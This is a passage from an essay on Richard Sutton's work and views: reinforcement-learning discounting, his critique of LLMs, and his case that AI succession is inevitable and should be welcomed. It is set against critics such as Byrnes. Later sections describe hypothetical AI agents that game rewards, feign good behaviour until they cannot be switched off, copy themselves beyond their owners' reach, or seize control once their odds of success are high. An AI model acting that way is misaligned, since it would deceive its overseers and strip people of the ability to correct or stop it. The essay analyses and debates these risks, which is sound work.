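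Real robots also raise a timing problem. Many reinforcement learning algorithms discount the future, so a reward counts for less the later it comes. In *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning*, De Asis and Sutton (2024) pointed out that the usual formula gives the first reward full weight, even though it arrives only after the action has taken some time. If a reward loses three quarters of its value with each second of delay, and a communication fault stretches one step to a full second, the reward at the end of that step should count for a quarter, but the usual formula counts it in full.

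Their correction starts discounting one step earlier. This doesn't change which behavior is best if all steps are equally long, because it shrinks every total by the same factor, but it can when step lengths vary. In simulations of a motorized arm, the corrected version never did worse when both versions had well-chosen step sizes, and sometimes it did much better. De Asis and Sutton did this work at the University of Alberta and didn't list Openmind among their funders, but Lupu and colleagues used the correction in the Ant's SAC experiments.

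### Sutton's case against large language models

A robot that walks at 4 cm/s looks modest compared with large language models (LLMs), which write software and prove theorems. Sutton objects that LLMs depend on human knowledge and stop learning when people start to use them. In 2023 he was already worried that they were drawing attention away from deeper questions, according to The Logic's *AI pioneer Sutton partners with ex-Meta executive's startup to combat industry groupthink*.

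Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" argued that methods which scale with computing power, such as search and learning, eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, his 2026 Sequoia Capital interview with Javed, he agreed in part that LLMs are a triumph of that idea, because training on the internet let developers use enormous amounts of computing power. But the internet is a finite store of human knowledge, and he expects reliance on it to hold the models back. He estimated that LLMs amount to about a quarter of intelligence.

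The interviewers objected that developers can generate unlimited artificial training data. Sutton called that "a big mistake", because a program that generates data describes a much smaller world than the real one. Javed added that somebody has to decide which data is good. To train a drone to navigate by echolocation, like a bat, a company would first need experts who knew what the training data should look like.

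When an interviewer brought up self-driving cars, which some companies train mostly in simulation and then adjust on real roads, Javed asked how many engineers had worked on the simulation and how often they had gone back to fix it. He doesn't object to simulators if the agent builds them from its own experience and can correct them. His objection to engineer-built simulators is mostly about cost. The car industry can afford the engineers, but nobody will pay for a custom simulator for every small job in every home and workshop.

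Sutton's position is harder to defend in mathematics. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The problems were new, so the models had no published solutions to copy. A model that learns from human text can therefore do more than repeat answers it has already seen.

However, developers train current LLMs with reinforcement learning as well as on human text, rewarding them for solving problems. Sutton's objection is strongest against supervised learning, where people supply the right answers. In their 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience", Sutton and his former student David Silver gave AlphaProof as an example of what learning from experience can do in mathematics. This DeepMind system started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million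 more by working with a proof checker. This example also weakens Javed's argument about artificial data, because in formal mathematics a computer can determine which proofs are good.

Sutton treats mathematics as a separate case. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that LLMs learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. When Patel raised mathematical problems, Sutton replied that the consequences of assumptions can be computed, while an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions in the physical world from experience. The distinction is reasonable, but it means his objection has much less force across a large area of intellectual work.

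He mocked the idea, in remarks to Sequoia Capital, that a system could have PhD-level expertise if it no longer learned anything. This is harder to defend. An LLM's weights normally stay fixed in use, and if the Olympiad models' weights did too while they worked on the problems, then systems that had stopped learning could still solve hard problems they had never seen.

Sutton's case is stronger when the necessary knowledge is local and keeps changing. Behdin and colleagues describe a system that Lyft introduced in 2021 to match drivers with passengers. It kept updating its estimates from the results of its own matches, and those matches also changed where drivers were for the next request. Drivers completed millions of additional rides a year, and Lyft's annual revenue rose by more than $30 million. The system's developers said it was hard to trust an algorithm that could update itself,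 so before the global launch they compared matching policies by switching back and forth between them.

Lyft's system isn't an LLM, and its success doesn't show that LLMs need to learn in the same way. Behdin and colleagues accept that regular retraining can count as continual learning too. They object that people usually decide when to retrain, often after performance has already dropped. A delay of a few months may hardly matter for a model that proves theorems, because the rules of logic stay the same, but new information about where to send drivers after a concert may be useless by the next morning.

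## Sutton on AI risk and AI succession, 2023 to 2026

Lyft's developers found it hard to trust a system that could update itself, even though it only paired drivers with passengers. Sutton wants agents that revise what they know at every moment. He expects AI to become more intelligent than people, and the leading role in the world to pass to AI or to people augmented by it. He calls this AI succession and thinks people should welcome it.

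### Three talks in 2023

Sutton had lectured on subjects such as AI risk and succession since at least 2013, but in the summer of 2023 he gave three talks on them in six weeks. The first was the Upper Bound keynote in which he announced Openmind. *Richard Sutton 리처드 서튼 교수가 말하는 AI와의 공존*, a post by the Korean blogger fishpoint, summarized his account of why people fear AI. Strong tribes have often enslaved or massacred weaker ones, so people expect a more intelligent AI to do the same to them. Many conclude that humans must control AI so that it serves only human interests, but Sutton disagreed.

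Taproot Edmonton reports that Sutton considered fears of extinction unfounded. He compared the AI he wanted to build to a child who might grow up to teach its parents something fundamental. "It won't be a utopia," he said, but he expected mostly good things.

On June 21, Sutton spoke at a University of Toronto conference about alignment, the effort to make AI systems' goals match human ones. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton asked who should decide those goals and called it arrogant to presume that human goals are best. He thought people and AI could live together in peace, as people with different goals mostly do. He didn't want every AI system to be free to have its own goals, and gave self-driving cars as an exception. But he said some AIs might be more like citizens than tools, and that keeping powerful ones as slaves would be unethical.

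The third talk, "AI Succession", was a keynote for the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on July 7. When Sutton shared it online, he wrote that people should prepare for succession but not fear it.

### Why he thinks succession is inevitable

Sutton laid out the argument most clearly in September 2025, in his interview with Dwarkesh Patel. It has four premises:

1. No government or organization decides for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
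2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable. This claim is broad enough that a world run by people with artificially improved memories might count, and someone who dreads being replaced by machines might not mind that at all.

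Humanity has no central authority today, but succession is inevitable only if it never gets one. Stopping AI would also take much less than agreement on how to run the world. Governments have never had that, yet in 1987 they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. A ban on superintelligence would be far harder because AI offers much more money and military power than those chemicals did, but that doesn't make it impossible. Sutton himself urges people to resist centralized control of AI, which would be unnecessary if such control were impossible.

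The premises about research are easier to accept. Brains show that physical things can be intelligent, and there is no obvious reason for progress to stop at the human level. Patel pointed out that AlphaZero surpassed AlphaGo, which could already beat any human at Go. But Sutton suggested at the National University of Singapore in June 2025 that superintelligent agents would take several decades, according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025).

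The weakest part of Sutton's argument is the claim that power goes to the most intelligent. It fits humans and chimpanzees fairly well, but the cleverest people rarely run countries. Money, armies and laws matter too. An AI would also need some use for power. The agents in the Alberta Plan would have one, because they pursue reward for as long as they run, and money or computing power helps with almost any goal. Sutton's premise is therefore more plausible for the kind of AI he wants to build than for AI in general.

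At the Toronto conference, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, said there were almost no cases in history of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Rifat reports that Sutton agreed and said he was looking for approaches that avoid dominance. The historical claim is doubtful, because humans have wiped out many species, often without meaning to. If the most intelligent beings are bound to gain power, something also has to stop them from using it to dominate everyone else.

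### Why he thinks people should welcome it

Succession could be terrible even if it is certain. Sutton acknowledged to Patel that there could be good outcomes and bad ones. To justify welcoming succession, he also needs the premise that the successors will probably make the world better by a standard that humans have reason to accept.

One of Sutton's reasons for optimism is that people have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, so building a mind would be a triumph of science. That is a good reason to be proud of the discovery, but people could still worry about its consequences, as physicists could about the atomic bomb.

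Another reason comes from what he calls the point of view of the universe. He describes four great stages: dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing designed beings. Humans, other animals and plants are "replicators", which make copies of themselves without understanding how they work. Parents can produce an intelligent child without knowing what intelligence is. Sutton argues that people will understand designed minds and can therefore change them more quickly and in more ways.

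Sutton's own OaK design makes this less convincing. Its designers could completely understand the code, which he hopes will be about five pages long. But the agent would invent its own concepts and subtasks while it ran, and the designers would have to study it to understand those, much as parents study a child.

Sutton also said that people can choose whether to see AIs as their offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified. Patel answered that kinship isn't enough, since the Nazis were human too and nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of them. Sutton replied that most people already have little influence over what happens, and that he is open to change because he finds the present state of the world "pretty bad". Patel said that a Russian who disliked the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of change the Bolsheviks had in mind.

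Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good, but he warned them against feeling entitled to it because they were "here first". Patel then suggested treating AI as parents treat a child, teaching it to be honest and to refuse to do harm but not planning its career. Sutton asked whether there were any values that everyone could agree on. Patel didn't think so, but said parents manage to teach their children without them. Sutton didn't object to teaching general principles, and added that any change should be voluntary rather than imposed.

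This is the most important safeguard he offers, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. A person can turn down a brain implant, but if succession is inevitable, even people who don't want it will have to live in a world that AI runs.

Sutton sometimes treats AI's inevitability as a reason to approve of it. In the abstract of *The future of AI* (Sutton, 2026), a talk he gave at UCLA in February, he wrote that AI can be viewed as the universe's inevitable next big step, "in which case" people should embrace it. But people don't embrace everything inevitable. They try to cure the diseases of old age, for example, even though old age is inevitable.

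His degree of optimism also varies. In Singapore he called the outcome an "unalloyed good", but three months later he acknowledged to Patel that it could be bad. In 2026, when a host from Sequoia Capital asked whether humans would become irrelevant if his company succeeded, he said, "I don't think that's true at all." He expected the world to become more exciting and interesting for humans.

### Cooperation without central control

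Sutton's answer to the dangers of AI is mostly political. He wants "decentralized cooperation", in which many people and AIs with different goals work together without a single authority in charge. His Amii profile calls him a libertarian. He thinks the politics of AI mirrors the politics of people. In Singapore he said that many calls for safety "are really calls for centralised control". He feared that central authorities would abuse their power or slow everything down with rules.

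He also thinks fear of AI can help cause the conflict people are afraid of. In his view, frightened people demand control, which divides parties that could have lived together peacefully, and an AI that develops where cooperation isn't rewarded will not cooperate. NUS News reports that he therefore wants to change the world AIs live in rather than the AIs themselves. He told a conference in September 2025 that certain people and organizations exaggerate and stoke this fear because they benefit from it, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). But others benefit from playing it down, including founders of AI companies, and Sutton has been such a founder since July 2026. Because people on both sides can benefit, the dispute has to be judged on the arguments.

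Sutton's worry about central control is reasonable, since a government that alone controlled a superintelligence could be very hard to remove. But safety rules don't have to put one body in charge, just as a country can require crash tests without building all the cars. Having no rules also doesn't guarantee that power will be widely spread. Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who is now one of the best-known people warning about AI, expects rich people to use it to replace workers, according to Fortune (2026).

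The larger problem is that cooperation between selfish parties depends on a balance of power. Suppose working with humans is worth 10 points a year to an AI for 50 years, or 500 in total, while seizing control is worth 1,000 points if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The AI does better by cooperating as long as its chance of success is below 50%. If people follow Sutton's advice and make cooperation more rewarding, for example by raising its value to 15 points a year, the threshold rises to 75%. But as the AI becomes more capable, its chance of success may pass 75% too, and it can then turn on people without any change in its goals.

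Part of Sutton's reply might be that there won't be just one AI. He told Sequoia Capital that he imagines many minds sharing a single design. In the Patel interview he gave a reason for them to stay separate. If an AI sent a copy of itself to learn about Indonesia, what the copy brought back might contain viruses or hidden goals that would take over the original. A network of wary AIs might well prevent any one of them from seizing control. But humans would be safe only if enough of those AIs had a reason to protect them.

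### Would these agents care about people?

Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on alignment for reinforcement learning agents, argues that they wouldn't, unless someone invents a new way to make them. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a response to Silver and Sutton's essay, Byrnes (2025) agrees with them that powerful AI will come from agents that learn by experience, but objects to their plan for steering such agents.

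Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could turn a user's wishes into rewards. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might reward the agent according to the user's heart rate, sleep and step count. The user could also report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the rewards accordingly.

Byrnes sees two ways for this to fail. The agent may earn the reward in a way nobody wanted, such as attaching the user's step counter to a paint shaker. It may also learn to want something other than the reward. An agent judges its plans with its value function, which can be badly wrong about a plan unlike anything the agent has tried. Normally the agent carries out the plan, gets a disappointing reward and corrects the estimate. But if the plan was to copy itself to a computer beyond its owners' reach, the correction comes too late.

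Today, developers deal with such failures by switching the system off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes expects this to work for quite a while. It stops working once the agent plans well enough to anticipate that people may switch it off, because the agent could then behave well until they can no longer do so.

Most people don't betray others every time they could get away with it, because they care about others and want to fit in. Byrnes thinks these feelings come from the brain's built-in reward system, and that nobody knows how to write a reward function that would produce them. An agent without them might cooperate in the 95% of cases where cooperating benefited it and not in the other 5%. He worries less about LLMs, because they pick up much of their behavior from human text. The Alberta Plan's agents lack this source of decent behavior by design, since they learn without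 special training sets.

Byrnes goes too far when he says people could be "all-but-certain" that a seemingly kind agent of this type was only pretending. Nobody has built one, and its behavior would depend on rewards and surroundings that nobody has chosen yet. But a much smaller chance of betrayal would still support his case, because the agents he describes would be extremely powerful. Byrnes doesn't accuse Sutton of wanting humans to die out, and notes that Sutton denies it, but he thinks Sutton is mistaken.

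Fortune reports that in August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton called on companies to give AI "maternal instincts", so that it would want to protect people rather than gain power over them. Sutton would rather change the AI's surroundings than the AI itself. If Byrnes is right, neither approach is enough yet, because nobody knows how to build such instincts and good surroundings only work while the AI still needs people.

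### Tool AI and agent AI

In the 2023 keynote, Sutton also used his distinction between agents and tools such as ChatGPT to reassure people who feared that tools would turn into agents by themselves. "Tool AI is not Agent AI, and can't become it," he said, adding that building an agent "takes a lot of work".

By 2026, developers had done much of that work. They had built LLM-based agents that could take a goal, make a plan, run programs, look at the results and try again, often for hours, without a person choosing each step. Companies had deliberately trained models to finish long tasks and given them access to computers.

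Sutton could still say that most of them aren't full agents, because their weights don't change while people use them. But that distinction is becoming less clear too. Javed told Sequoia Capital that two of Cursor's coding models, Tab and Composer, were examples of continual learning, though inefficient ones. An LLM-based agent that works alone for hours also doesn't fit Sutton's description of a tool as something powerful only in a person's hands.

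So he was right that building agents takes deliberate effort, but this isn't very comforting. Companies have strong reasons to make the effort because agents are useful, and Sutton was seeking donors for this work in the same speech. People can also be surprised by what an agent does even when they built it on purpose. Byrnes gives the example of a boat in the video game Coast Runners. Its programmers wanted it to follow the race course, but it scored points by spinning in circles while on fire. An agent that found a similar shortcut outside a game could do real damage.

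Not all agents are dangerous. Another speaker at Upper Bound presented Gran Turismo Sophy, which used reinforcement learning to learn to outdrive people in a racing video game. Taproot Edmonton described it as a kind of agent AI, but it can't do any harm outside the game. How dangerous an agent is depends on its goals and what it can affect, which Sutton's distinction leaves out.

### How far this applies to Openmind

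The Alberta Plan, Openmind's research agenda, contains one general judgment about the future. In a passage that Taproot Edmonton quotes, Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski admit that "every powerful technology contains the potential for abuse", but say they are convinced that more far-sighted and complex intelligence will be good for the world overall. This view is optimistic, but many people who want humans to stay in charge would agree with it. The institute uses the plan as a starting point for research, so its staff don't have to share that view.

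Sutton's politics show more clearly in how the institute publishes. NUS News describes decentralized cooperation as Openmind's operating model and quotes Sutton on its open publication: "No country can dominate and control this research output." He said in Singapore that the institute would probably put its headquarters there, because Singapore doesn't make AI institutes sign agreements to keep their work from certain other countries. In March 2026, Openmind's website still described it as a nonprofit incorporated in Canada and didn't mention a move.

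Open publication can spread knowledge without spreading power, as the patent lawyer Jim Hinton implied when he objected to the Huawei gift. It also can't be undone. That hardly matters for a better way to set step sizes, but if somebody got OaK to work and published it, anyone with enough compute could run it for any purpose.

One of Openmind Research Institute's research questions is how synthetic and human minds can "coexist, cohabit, and co-operate". This sounds more like living side by side than like succession. The question could include work on safety, but it could equally include a prosthetic arm that learns what its wearer wants. The institute's homepage has no safety policy or description of a safety project. The papers that carry Openmind's name are about step sizes, more reliable updates and a small walking robot.

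Little of this work seems dangerous in itself, but agents that never stop learning pose a safety problem that Openmind would be well placed to study. A developer can test a frozen model before release and know that its weights won't change, but an agent that learns at run time could pass every test in January and behave differently by June. Lupu and colleagues saw a harmless version of this when their robot's walking sometimes collapsed for reasons they couldn't explain. Research on catastrophic forgetting might help, since an agent that keeps its old skills might also keep any restraint it has learned.

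Openmind doesn't mention AI succession on its homepage, or say what Modayil and the Research Fellows think of it. Their work on the Alberta Plan doesn't show their view either, because a researcher can want agents that learn better and still want humans to stay in charge of them.
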